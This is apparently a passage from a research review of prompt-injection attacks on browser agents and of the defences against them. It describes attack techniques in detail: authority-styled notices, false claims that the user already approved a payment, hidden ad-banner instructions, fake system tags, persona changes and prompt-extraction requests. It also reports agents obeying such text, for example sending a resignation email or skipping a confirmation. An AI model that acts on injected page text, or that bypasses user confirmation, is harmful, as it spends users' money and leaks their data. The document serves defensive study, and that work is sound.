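| Social proof (others have done this) | 172 | 32% |
| Consistency (you have done this before) | 170 | 31% |
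| Reciprocity (a favour in return) | 134 | 25% |
| Authority (policy requires it) | 130 | 24% |
| Scarcity (access ends soon) | 130 | 24% |
| Liking (a friendly, grateful tone) | 113 | 21% |
| Unity (we are on the same team) | 99 | 18% |
| *Manipulation method* | | |
| Strings of odd characters after the instruction | 232 | 31% |
| Invented reasoning steps | 226 | 30% |
| Invented examples of the same click | 226 | 30% |
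| Role-play | 154 | 20% |
| Order to disregard earlier instructions | 110 | 15% |

Appeals to authority did no better than average and scored eight points below social proof, which suggests that these models don't defer to official language more than to other appeals.

This doesn't show that a claim of authority has no effect, because TRAP has no plain notice for comparison that requests the same click without giving a reason. The sample texts for all seven principles also tie the click to the user's task, for instance by presenting it as the way to reach the information. That shared claim could account for the whole 24%. Or authority could add a good deal to a plain notice, and social proof could add more.

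The figure for consistency is relevant to waivers. In the sample text, the writer falsely tells the agent that it has always clicked there before and that its memory will confirm this. Someone who falsely writes that the user has already approved a payment is also inventing a history, and an agent without a reliable record of its past can't easily check either claim.

Orders to disregard earlier instructions were the least effective. The sample order is worded as a policy update and also covers security checks, so it is the closest thing in TRAP to a waiver. It may have done poorly more because of its familiar wording than because it claimed to be policy, since models have become less likely to obey the direct commands used in early injections. Still, the result counts against the simplest version of the authorship explanation, in which a model obeys whatever instruction it reads.

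Some individual runs suggest deference to authority more strongly than the benchmark totals do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was collecting bad reviews of a pizza restaurant when it found the policy notice in four of the review slots. It reasoned that a policy was blocking the reviews and that it had to accept the terms to read them. On a related task, it encountered a friendly offer of a shortcut and told the user the content looked suspicious. Korgul and colleagues infer that safety training prepares models better for social engineering than for institutional language. That is plausible, but they picked these runs as illustrations, and over the whole benchmark Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave in most often to appeals to consistency and reciprocity.

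### Buttons, links and blank boxes

Buttons accounted for 735 of the 948 successful attacks in TRAP, but this count doesn't compare buttons and links fairly, because each combination of task and text used only one of the two. Korgul and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on a single email task, with 35 pairs of attacks that differed only in whether they used a button or a link. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% of the buttons and 9% of the links. GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each clicked 46% of the buttons and 6% of the links.

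The agents worked from the accessibility tree, which has no colours or sizes, so visual prominence can't explain this gap. One possible reason is that people who write emails or reviews can't usually add buttons to a site, so an agent may mistake an injected button for the work of whoever built the page. Nobody has tested this, and models may also have seen many more examples of agents clicking buttons.

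Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, ran an older experiment with agents that did see the screen. They placed pop-ups over desktop programs and websites and tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared, and they completed about half as many tasks as usual. By default, the pop-up displayed a summary of the user's request and the exact coordinates to click, neither of which a real attacker could count on knowing. When the researchers replaced the coordinates with a request to click "here", agents that worked from screenshots alone clicked in only 11% of steps, because they had trouble locating the pop-up.

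Zhang and colleagues also tried pop-ups with no text, and agents clicked these in no more than 4% of steps. Halving the size of a normal pop-up lowered the click rate by at most six points. A conspicuous rectangle is therefore not enough to draw clicks, but a smaller pop-up works almost as well as a full-sized one if the agent can read it. Because the blank pop-ups also had no "OK" label, this test is weak evidence about whether agents are drawn to things that look like buttons.

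To find out what the agents had noticed, the researchers read the agents' reasoning from 50 successful attacks on each of two kinds of agent. Agents that worked only from screenshots mentioned the "OK" label in 52% of cases and the summary of the user's task in 2%. Agents that also had the accessibility tree mentioned the label in 6% and the summary in 62%. Buttons may therefore matter more to agents that work only from screenshots. But written reasoning is an imperfect guide, because in some runs an agent described a sensible next step, never mentioned the pop-up, and clicked it anyway.

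### A step on the way to the user's goal

In a further test, Korgul and colleagues reworded no more than a fifth of each injected text for one calendar task and one food-delivery task. The new versions named the thing the user had asked about, where the originals had promised access to "the content". Successes rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on the calendar task and from 14 to 35 on the food task.

Only the notice's fit to the task changed, while the rest of the argument, including any claim of authority, stayed the same. This makes the test the most direct evidence that agents take such notices for a required step. The test was small, with 35 runs per model in each condition, and results differed between models. Tailoring the notice raised its success rate against DeepSeek-R1 from 9% to 43% on the calendar task but lowered it from 23% to 20% on the food task. Against GPT-5, successes rose from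 one to two on the calendar task and stayed at zero on the food task. Korgul and colleagues call these the two most vulnerable tasks, which seems inconsistent with their untailored success rates of 3% and 7%, since the benchmark average is 25%.

The 2024 pop-up study had already found a similar result. Zhang and colleagues replaced the summary of the user's task with either a fake virus alert or a guess at the task based on the screen's contents. The table shows the share of steps in which the agent clicked.

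| Headline of the pop-up | GPT-4 Turbo, desktop, screenshots only | GPT-4 Turbo, desktop, with accessibility tree | GPT-4o, websites, with accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's actual task | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| Fake virus alert | 90% | 58% | 1% |
| A guess at the user's task | 54% | 34% | 8% |

The headline that matched the task did best in every column. The virus alert, a false security notice of the kind that works well on people, had a success rate ranging from 90% to almost zero, depending on the agent and its environment. If agents generally deferred to security warnings, that rate would have varied less. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training on text protected the agents that could read the alert in the accessibility tree, while the agent that only saw it tried to deal with the virus before starting on the user's request.

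The failed attacks fit the same pattern. Agents tended to ignore the pop-up when the user wanted information already on the page, or when the request named a familiar tool, such as the terminal, that was already open. In both situations, the agent could see how to finish the task without the pop-up.

In TRAP, DeepSeek-R1 was looking for a deadline in an email when it found an injected "Click here" button. It wrongly concluded, in its stated reasoning, that clicking would reveal the rest of the message. An agent that never clicked to reveal content would fail at many ordinary tasks. The injected text used social proof rather than a claim of authority.

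Attention to the user's goal may also help protect an agent. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 tasks with hidden dangers, such as phishing emails. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused these tasks when working alone but had gone ahead with them when another model planned the work and passed it on in small pieces. On a fresh run with the user's original request, it did harm in 28% of the tasks, compared with 79% when it was given the full list of subtasks instead. The study did not test notices, but its results suggest that a model needs to know what the user is trying to achieve in order to notice that a step doesn't belong.

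### Losing track of the author

Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025) used a notice with no button in *DoomArena*, so a prominent button can't explain their results. They imagined an attacker who buys advertising space and puts an injection in the banner's alternative text, the description that screen readers use in place of an image. People looking at the page don't see this text, but an agent that works from the accessibility tree does. The injection was written as a set of mandatory safety instructions and demanded an extra "safety" step, which was to register at an outside address before helping the user.

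Boisvert and colleagues tested it on copies of Reddit (114 tasks) and of an online shop (192 tasks). They repeated the test with Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, monitoring the conversation.

| Model | Reddit | Reddit, with Llama Guard | Shop | Shop, with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 76.3% | 35.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 63.2% | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.2% | 46.9% | 25.0% | 17.2% |

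To obey, the agent had to leave the page and open an address it had found in an advertisement's description. No sensible reader would expect an advertiser to set rules for the user's assistant, so these models either didn't consider the source or gave it no weight. We don't know how much the official tone contributed, because there was no neutral banner for comparison. Tone alone can't explain the figures, since the same text was much more effective on Reddit than in the shop.

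Llama Guard made little difference, but Boisvert and colleagues had set it to flag only the abuse of code interpreters, so this was hardly a fair test. In a second defence, GPT-4o read the conversation as a judge and aborted the task if it found something unsafe. This stopped every attack, but the aborts also meant that the agents completed none of their tasks while under attack.

As an agent, GPT-4o followed the banner in four out of five Reddit tasks, yet as a judge it caught the same text every time. The model could evidently recognise the injection when that was its job, but failed to do so while working for a user. A perfect score against one fixed text doesn't mean that the judge would withstand an attacker who adapted to it. Ding and colleagues found a related pattern in Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus. On tasks without pop-ups, these models almost always refused at the first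 step if they refused at all, and they rarely reconsidered later, when a notice at the checkout would appear.

Telling agents where a notice comes from has given them only limited protection. Zhang and colleagues replaced the "OK" on their pop-ups with the word "ADVERTISEMENT", and agents still clicked in more than 55% of steps in every set-up. A line in the system prompt telling the agent to ignore pop-ups had almost no effect. A more specific warning, which also covered instructions to click, cut the attack's success rate by a quarter on average. The rate fell from 93% to 52% for the agent that used only screenshots but barely changed for the one on websites. Repeating the warning at every step worked better, but the agent still clicked at least once in 32% of tasks, and in 44% after the experimenters shortened the pop-up's wording. The researchers think the agents couldn't tell a pop-up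 from the rest of the screen, in which case they couldn't follow an instruction to ignore pop-ups.

If models judge who wrote a text by how it looks, fake formatting should make attacks more successful. *DoomArena* also tested a pop-up with hidden text that imitated the layout of an accessibility tree. For GPT-4o in the shop, the attack success rate rose from 35% with the banner to 93% with the pop-up. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it barely changed, from 41% to 43%. The pop-up also differed from the banner in wording and position, so the formatting may not explain the whole increase.

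The pop-ups from 2024 gave agents an unfair choice because they had no close button. Ding and colleagues corrected this in April 2026. In 50 of their tasks, one model described the agent's last three screenshots, and another used that description to write a pop-up about what the agent was doing. The pop-up claimed that the action couldn't go ahead, for example because a file was locked or a security policy required authorisation. It had accept and reject buttons, and either would close it. The attack counted as successful if the agent accepted in any of three runs.

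Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted in 94% of the tasks, Claude 4.5 Opus in 44%, and six open models in 92% to 100%. These figures count every task in which the model accepted at least once in three runs. This raises the rates but doesn't explain the gap between the two Claude models, which grows from 50 to 60 points if a task counts only when the model accepted all three times.

Both models met the same pop-up while removing two programs from a list of favourites. Sonnet read it as a genuine security requirement and clicked the button to authorise the change. Unlike Sonnet, Opus considered where the pop-up had come from, decided it was probably malicious, and used the ordinary menu instead. Pop-ups produced the largest difference between the two models of any of the benchmark's twelve categories, which the researchers attribute to Opus's stronger reasoning. The pop-ups had all the elements at issue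 here: an official tone, a link to the task and a button to press.

Agents can also follow malicious instructions that people can see. Ding and colleagues re-ran 216 tasks from VPI-Bench, an earlier benchmark that displays the instruction on the screen. Working only from screenshots, Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out the instruction in 65% of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 44%. In TRAP, adding screenshots to the accessibility tree made no significant difference. On the calendar site, 9% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without screenshots and 10% with them.

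### Which mistakes fit which models

The evidence suggests that the models of 2024 acted on such notices because they did not properly consider who wrote them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet clicked pop-ups that had a button, and they also followed instructions hidden in an advertisement's description, which had no button. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo kept clicking in most steps even when the pop-up was labelled as an advertisement. The models were much more likely to comply when the text related to the user's task. An official tone was not necessary and did not reliably work.

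The models of 2025 vary more. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B are the most likely to be acting out of deference, because of the seven principles, they failed most often against authority. DeepSeek-R1 was most vulnerable to authority combined with invented reasoning steps. It also responded most to tailoring on the calendar task, so the official tone and the apparent relevance to the task may reinforce each other in its case. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick gave in most often to offers of a favour in return. GPT-5 gave in most often to social proof and consistency, and 77 of its 80 failures involved a button.

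Despite these differences, many of the same attacks work on several models. An attack that worked on GPT-5 also worked on each of the other five models 83% of the time on average, whereas one that worked on DeepSeek-R1 carried over only 39% of the time. The better models seem to share the other models' weaknesses but have fewer of them, although part of the overlap may arise because some tasks expose any agent to the injected text more than others do.

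A model can learn to question the source of a notice, as Claude 4.5 Opus did, but other models may not, even one from the same company and year, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Even Opus accepted a false prerequisite at least once in 22 of 50 tasks. None of these experiments includes a commercial model released in 2026, so the rates may be out of date.

Not all of the explanations apply to a waiver. An agent complies with a prerequisite notice to get past an obstacle, whereas a waiver removes one. The agent in the shop doesn't have to visit a strange site or accept any terms. It only has to press the payment button it was going to press anyway, so it has fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. But a model that works out who wrote the notice needs no special skill with waivers, because the answer is the same as for any other text on the page.

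## The case for training agents to discount false authority

Claude 4.5 Opus avoided a false security pop-up by considering where it had come from. Supporters of training want every agent to do this routinely. An attacker can reword a notice but can't change the fact that it arrived as web content, so a model that tracks where text came from doesn't need a list of suspicious phrases. It can still use the page for prices and delivery dates. And because it discounts the false claim on its own, it doesn't have to interrupt the user.

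The software around the model already records where each text came from, and some models can already recognize a false notice. In *DoomArena*, GPT-4o caught every copy of a notice when acting as a judge, but often obeyed the same notice when acting as an agent. Training could teach models to use this ability when they act as agents. The same skill would cover all three forms of notice, because a stranger has no right to waive a confirmation or demand an extra step.

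Developers have four main methods. They can train the model on a ranked order of instructions, train it on attacks they have discovered, mark untrusted text so the model can recognize it, or have a separate classifier scan each page.

### Teaching the ranking

To train a model to follow an order of authority like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, a developer can collect conversations in which a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked one, such as when a web page contains an instruction. For each conversation, the developer obtains the answer the model would have given without the lower-ranked instruction, then trains the model to make that answer more likely. Wallace and colleagues proposed this kind of training in 2024 as the "instruction hierarchy". A related method, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer an answer that does the user's task over one that obeys the planted instruction.

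*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) collects results for many of these defences. Several commercial models did badly on PIArena, a benchmark that plants instructions in passages the model retrieves. GPT-4o mini followed the planted instructions in 76% of cases, even though OpenAI had trained it to resist injections. The rate was 70% for GPT-5 and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

More recent results from training open models look better. A method called SecPO reportedly cut the rate of successful attacks on a 27-billion-parameter model from 26.9% to zero on AgentDojo. The model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks (90.7%, up from 89.7%), which supports the claim that training need not make an agent less useful. However, these figures come from the method's developers, and the attackers had not adapted their texts to the defence.

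### Attack and retrain

A model trained on past attacks may fail against a new one, so OpenAI searches for new attacks itself. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent.

OpenAI trained a language model to act as the attacker, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent against the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the draft, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses before outsiders do.

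The company then trains a new version of the agent against the best attacks, especially those that still work, so it learns to ignore the injected instructions and keep to the user's request. Engineers also use the records to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

In one attack found this way, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read a malicious email in the inbox, treated it as authoritative and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI designs the agent to ask for confirmation before it sends an email, but doesn't explain what happened to that step in this case.

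OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that the company's human testers and outside reports had missed, including some that led the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI had released a retrained agent to all Atlas users by December 2025. It gives no success rates before or after the retraining, so its account shows that the cycle finds real weaknesses but not how much safer the agent became.

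### Marking text in the prompt

Developers can also make the boundary between instructions and data easier to see. "Spotlighting" puts markers around untrusted text, and a "sandwich" repeats the user's instruction after it. Both are easy to add, but the markers are text, so an attacker can imitate them.

A developer can prevent imitation by using reserved tokens that the software never produces from page text. The model then needs training to learn what these tokens mean. Penman compared several such approaches on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, using attacks written without knowledge of the defences.

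The first two columns come from SEP, a test that adds a harmless extra question either to the user's instruction or to a passage. Utility is the share of these questions the model answers when they appear in the instruction, and separation is the share it ignores when they appear in the passage. The TensorTrust attacks come from an online game in which players try to make a model grant access without the right code. The PIArena column covers one set of 200 passages.

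| Defence | SEP separation | SEP utility | TensorTrust attacks that succeeded | PIArena attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 92.5% | 35.3% | 97.5% |
| Sandwich | 40.0% | 93.2% | 25.8% | 95.0% |
| Spotlighting | 47.9% | 93.6% | 34.5% | 48.0% |
| Reserved tokens, with training | 98.1% | 68.4% | 7.7% | 7.0% |
| SecAlign's training method | 95.4% | 14.7% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Semantic overlay | 98.8% | 93.1% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

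Spotlighting did little against the TensorTrust attacks, even though no attack tried to imitate its markers. Training worked far better but often taught the model to ignore too much. The model trained with reserved tokens still did its main task but frequently skipped the extra question, even when the question was part of the trusted instruction. SecAlign's utility was low partly because Penman's training data taught the model to reject trivia answers, and SEP's utility test asks for trivia. SEP also resembles Penman's training data, so the last two columns are fairer tests of how well each method handles unfamiliar attacks.

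### A mark inside the model

The overlay in the last row is Penman's own method. Inside a language model, each token has a list of numbers (4,096 in Qwen3.5-9B), called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. A semantic overlay edits the residual stream only at the positions of untrusted text.

When the software retrieves a page, it marks the positions of the page's tokens. Before every layer except the first, a small trained network reads the numbers h at each marked position and adds a correction:

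h ← h + W_out( SiLU(W_g n(h)) ⊙ W_in n(h) ), where n(h) = h / rms(h).

The function n rescales h to a standard size. W_g and W_in are learned matrices that each compress the result to 128 numbers. SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. W_out expands the product back to 4,096 numbers and starts at zero, so the overlay changes nothing until training begins. The original model's weights never change.

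For training, Penman planted an instruction in a passage and recorded how the original model answered without it. The overlay learned to produce that answer whether or not the instruction was there. Other examples required the model to quote marked text exactly or check an access code inside it, so that the model wouldn't learn to ignore marked text altogether. Training took about four hours on eight high-end processors.

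Penman compares the mark to a processor's no-execute bit, which stops a computer from running stored data as a program. Someone who writes a web page can't create or remove the mark, because it isn't text. But the model's response to the mark is only learned, and page text can still influence it.

A much simpler edit at the same positions, with about 4% as many trained parameters, did almost as well on most tests. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training an edit on the right tokens, not from the network's design. This supports the idea that models mainly need reliable information about where text came from.

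The overlay also worked in AgentDojo, the only one of Penman's tests in which an agent takes several steps. The injected text there resembles a prerequisite notice, and its success rate fell from 12.8% to zero across 949 attacked tasks.

### Nine kinds of authority claim

Penman then gave another language model, GLM 5.2, an accurate description of what the overlay was for and asked it to find a way past. It ran 222 probes in two rounds against an earlier version of the overlay and could see how the defended model answered. Nine kinds of direct claim to authority worked without the overlay, and all of them failed with it:

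- direct commands
- counterfeit system or developer tags
- attempts to give the model a new persona
- commands about the answer itself, such as an order not to summarise the passage
- false quotations from a trusted source, such as the system's instructions
- labels that call the attacker's part of the passage trusted and the rest untrusted
- a fabricated developer's note that tells the model to leave something out
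- a claim that the user's question is out of date, with a replacement
- a request for the system prompt, hidden among the steps of a delegated procedure

Of the tactics in these probes, only direct commands also appeared among the about 800 benchmark attacks that Penman checked, so the model seems to have learned something broader than the wording of known attacks. The false quotation and the developer's note are the closest to a policy notice. But the model only had to write an answer in these probes, and Penman doesn't report one in which an agent could skip a confirmation.

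### What still got through

The successful probes involved delegation. If the developer told the model to follow the steps in a document, it followed them, including the attacker's. When the developer also forbade an output that those steps would produce, the model's behavior split four to two across six nearly identical probes. The shop has much the same structure, with a delegated checkout process and a developer's rule against paying without being asked. Penman's training data contained no examples of which instruction to follow in such a conflict.

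Persistent attackers also succeeded more often. In PIArena's harder test, a language model rewrites the injection in response to the defended model's answers, with up to about 100 attempts per item. This attack succeeded on 10.8% of 400 items with the overlay and 97% without it. An attacker who could use the model's internals to calculate which characters to add succeeded on 36 of 50 items. Further training against simulated attacks reduced that to 7.

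An earlier attempt at this further training used a stored collection of attacks, and the overlay learned to block those but not new ones. The version that worked computed a new attack at every training step. The earlier version's failure to block new attacks is also a good reason for OpenAI to keep running its cycle instead of retraining Atlas once.

Some of the successful texts contained no instruction. In at least one, the attacker stated a falsehood and the model repeated it. In another test, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning had ten attempts per item against an overlay with the further training. Penman read every apparent success and found that the model had followed a planted instruction or false premise on 31.4% of 1,024 items. Most of these successful attacks relied on false premises.

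A waiver can work the same way. The claim that a user has already approved a payment is not an instruction, so a model could refuse every instruction on the page and still believe the claim.

### The cost to ordinary work

The overlay reduces accuracy and speed very little on short texts. On questions about Wikipedia passages, the model scored 48.4 out of 100 with the passage marked and 48.8 without. It copied all 500 test passages exactly. When given a single prompt, it took 5 to 21 milliseconds longer to start answering, depending on the prompt's length.

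Long texts are more of a problem. When Penman marked every passage in prompts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, the share of correct answers fell by 8 and 8.5 percentage points. It did not change significantly at 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. The training examples were much shorter than the long prompts, so training on longer ones might help, but for now an agent that reads long pages would be noticeably less accurate.

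The further training against attacks reduced how often the model copied strings of random tokens exactly, from 93% to 28%. The model still copied ordinary passages and account-style keys well.

All of this comes from one researcher's work on two small open models, tested with text. Many web agents read screenshots, so a developer would have to mark regions of an image instead.

### Classifiers that scan the page

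A page classifier is meant to keep the notice from reaching the agent. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) describe one for browser agents in *BrowseSafe* (a different Zhang from the author of the pop-up study). They use the name for both the classifier and the benchmark they built to train and test it. The benchmark has 14,719 sample pages, some with injections and some without. The harmless pages include features that attackers also use, such as hidden form fields, so the classifier can't just flag anything that looks unusual.

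The developer first marks every tool that can return untrusted content. When the agent uses one of these tools, the system takes the raw text rather than another model's summary and splits long pages into pieces. A classifier checks the pieces in parallel while the agent plans its next step. If it flags any piece, the system withholds the whole page and gives the agent a short explanation that leaves out the details of the attack. The researchers propose sending borderline cases to a slower model that reasons before answering.

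The classifier caught 84.1% of the attacks in the test set, and 97.8% of the pages it flagged contained one. It took less than a second. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its best overall setting, caught 80.1% and was in a group of configurations that took 23 to 36 seconds. PromptGuard-2, a much smaller classifier, caught about 22%.

Zhang and colleagues set the classifier to flag about 1% of harmless pages by mistake, although their published accuracy figures imply nearly 2%. Even at 1%, an agent that read 50 harmless pages for one task would have about a 40% chance of having at least one blocked, if the errors were independent. If only one address in 100,000 contains an injection, as the scan of real websites suggested, the classifier would block about 1,000 harmless pages for every page with an attack. The ratio would be lower on sites that attackers favour.

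Official language makes attacks harder to detect. Across more than 20 models, balanced accuracy (where guessing scores 50%) averaged 84.9% for attacks written as explicit commands and 77.1% for attacks that used professional language to present the request as normal procedure, as the shop's notice does. The classifier also did worse when the text was placed in ways it hadn't seen in training, with its overall score dropping from 0.905 to 0.788, where 1 is perfect.

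A notice that waives confirmation might be especially hard to catch. The researchers say nearly all of their attacks involve sending data somewhere it shouldn't go, but an agent that pays the right shop without asking sends nothing to a stranger. BrowseSafe also doesn't read images, so it would miss a notice that appears only in an image.

### The rates that developers report

Anthropic publishes results from prompt injection tests in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. The tests differ in what the agent does, how many attempts the attacker has and whether safeguards outside the model are on, so rates from different tests are not comparable.

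| Claude model | Test | Attempts allowed | Outside safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's browser test | 100 per environment | off | 8.0% of attacks succeeded |
| Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's browser test | 100 per environment | on, improved version | 1.4% of attacks succeeded |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | off | 17.8% chance of a success |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | off | 78.6% chance of at least one |
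| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | on | 57.1% chance of at least one |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | unclear | 2.0% chance of at least one |
| Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | unclear | unclear | no successes |

Anthropic's browser figures for Opus 4.5 give the share of all attacks that succeeded, using an adaptive attacker that combined techniques known to work. The figures for Opus 4.6, from its February 2026 system card as reported by VentureBeat, give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once. A model could therefore score 1.4% on the first measure and much higher on the second.

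Prompt injections are much more likely to succeed when attackers can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan test, one strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would almost always produce at least one success. The 63% figure suggests that the model resists reliably in some situations and is weak in others.

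The newest of these results, from July 2026, are much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports that the attack success rate in Gray Swan's 15-attempt test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic says that Opus 5's largest agent safety improvement over Opus 4.8 was in resisting injection during coding, computer use and browser use. Boris Cherny, quoted in Willison (2026), calls Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet".

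If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes in 129 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2.3%. How much of a model's resistance comes from training also depends on whether safeguards helped it. In the browser test of Opus 4.5, the improved safeguards mattered more than the choice of model. Across four Claude models, attack success rates ranged from 8.0% to 13.8% without safeguards and from 1.4% to 2.4% with the improved ones.

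A good result on a developer's test may not carry over to notices about confirmation. Opus 4.5 still accepted many of the false prerequisites in Ding and colleagues' pop-up test, and nobody has published Opus 5's results on that test.

### Does the agent need to know whether the notice is true?

OpenAI objects that filters often lack the context to recognise a lie, and this objection applies to page classifiers. A classifier that receives only the page can't verify the shop's notice, and if it blocks the page, the agent also loses the price and the product description.

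Defenders of training can answer that the agent doesn't need to know whether the notice is genuine, because even a genuine shop policy covers only the shop's own dialogue. The agent can believe the notice and still ask the user before paying. This is a strong reply to notices about policy, and the failure of nine kinds of authority claim is some evidence that a model can learn to make this distinction.

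The reply is weaker when the notice states that the user has already approved the payment, because then it matters whether the claim is true. The agent can look for the approval in the user's own messages, which the software labels separately, and training could teach it to trust only those messages on this point. This check would fail if the user had approved the payment through a window whose record never reached the model. No known experiment tests whether agents can learn it.

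### When the notice is genuine

Some notices state real requirements. A shop may need the customer to accept its terms or choose an identity check for collecting a parcel, and an agent that ignored all such messages would leave many orders unfinished. Training can push a model towards ignoring legitimate instructions. On TensorTrust, the overlay reduced the model's acceptance of genuine access codes from 99.8% to 96.2%. A version of the overlay for another model sometimes summarised a passage when the user had asked it to answer a question inside the passage.

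Defenders reply that an agent can discount a notice's authority without ignoring its content. It can read the terms, see that the order depends on them, and continue if accepting them is plainly part of what the user asked for. When the case is doubtful and the stakes are high, it can ask the user, as OpenAI advises. This is sensible, but it means that an agent that handles genuine notices well will sometimes have to interrupt the user, which gives up part of the original promise.

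OpenAI doesn't expect training to remove the need for confirmation requests. It considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved", designs Atlas to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email, and advises users to check those requests carefully.

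## The case for asking the user

A shopper knows what she meant to buy and whether she has already approved a payment, while her agent can only infer both. If someone has falsely written on the checkout page that she approved the payment, she can tell at once that it's false, even if she has never heard of prompt injection. People who favour confirmation steps therefore want the agent to show her what it is about to do and wait for her answer before it pays, sends a message or shares personal data.

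Asking the user is appealing in large part because it happens after the agent has read the page and made any mistake, but before the mistake does any harm. The user has a chance to catch it whether the agent deferred to official language, lost track of who wrote the notice or put the wrong size in the basket. This holds even for attacks that no developer has trained against. OpenAI (2025) said of Operator, an earlier browser agent, that explicit confirmation removes most of the risk of the agent giving away private data by accident.

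Asking also takes little of the shopper's time if the agent does it rarely. She can undo a search or empty a basket, so the agent needs to ask only before it places an order. Reading a name and a total takes her a few seconds, whereas getting money back can take weeks.

When an agent must ask the user to confirm a purchase, an attacker has to get past the user as well as the model. The confirmation protects her much less if she sees only the agent's account of the purchase, because whatever misled the agent may mislead her too. It doesn't protect her at all if the question never appears or if she approves the purchase without looking.

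### When Chrome and ChatGPT ask

In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025), Nathan Parker of Google's Chrome security team describes three cases in which the browser's agent is meant to check with the user. The user has to confirm before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, which code identifies by checking the address against a list. The user also has to confirm before Chrome signs in to a site with a password from Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. Parker writes that before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step.

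The first two triggers don't depend on how the model interprets a page, but they may not help in the shop. An ordinary shop is unlikely to be on a list of banks and clinics. The password trigger works only if the agent has to sign in, and a user who approves a sign-in hasn't approved a payment. If she is already logged in, only the third trigger is left, and it requires the model to recognise that this click needs her permission. A waiver is written to defeat that trigger, though Chrome has other safeguards, including a second model that checks each action.

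Google's illustration shows an agent shopping for T-shirts that offers the user a "Take over task" button. Handing over the last step protects the user better than a yes-or-no question in one respect, because she sees the real checkout page and places the order herself. But the page can still mislead her, and she has to do more of the work.

Operator had a similar "takeover mode". According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the agent asked users to type in their own login and payment details, and didn't collect the details or take screenshots while they typed. An agent that never has the card number can't be tricked into entering it. But many shops keep a customer's card on file, which lets the agent make a purchase just by clicking.

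According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained ChatGPT's agent, the successor to Operator, to ask the user for confirmation before any action that affects the outside world. When the agent uses its visual browser somewhere sensitive, such as a logged-in email or bank account, ChatGPT also turns on Watch Mode for the rest of the task. Watch Mode pauses the agent whenever the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.

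The same document lists, among other mistakes, the risk that the agent "fails to get user confirmation when it should". It gives two safeguards against these mistakes, user confirmations and Watch Mode. Confirmations can't help when the agent skips them, which leaves only Watch Mode. Watch Mode keeps the user at the screen, but she has to notice that the agent didn't ask and stop it before the payment goes through.

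For newer models, OpenAI has moved much of the rule into a written policy. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the model learns to follow a confirmation policy supplied with each conversation, and that developers can adapt this policy. In ChatGPT the policy is in the system message, so OpenAI can correct it quickly without retraining the model. The policy has a high rank, but the model still reads it as text in the same sequence as the shop's page.

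### How often agents ask when they should

OpenAI publishes how often its agents ask for confirmation when they should. The table combines figures from three of its documents.

| Agent or model | Reported | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | Confirmations in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, first version | May 2025 | not given | not given | 92% |
| Operator, based on o3 | May 2025 | 100% | not given | 94% |
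| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 100% | 99.9% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The figures in the last column may not all come from the same test. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it gave the two versions of Operator slightly lower scores than it had two months earlier. It also said the 91% was an underestimate, because many of the failures counted in its test weren't real failures. With those caveats, the general rate has hardly changed in over a year, while the agents have asked about payments almost every time.

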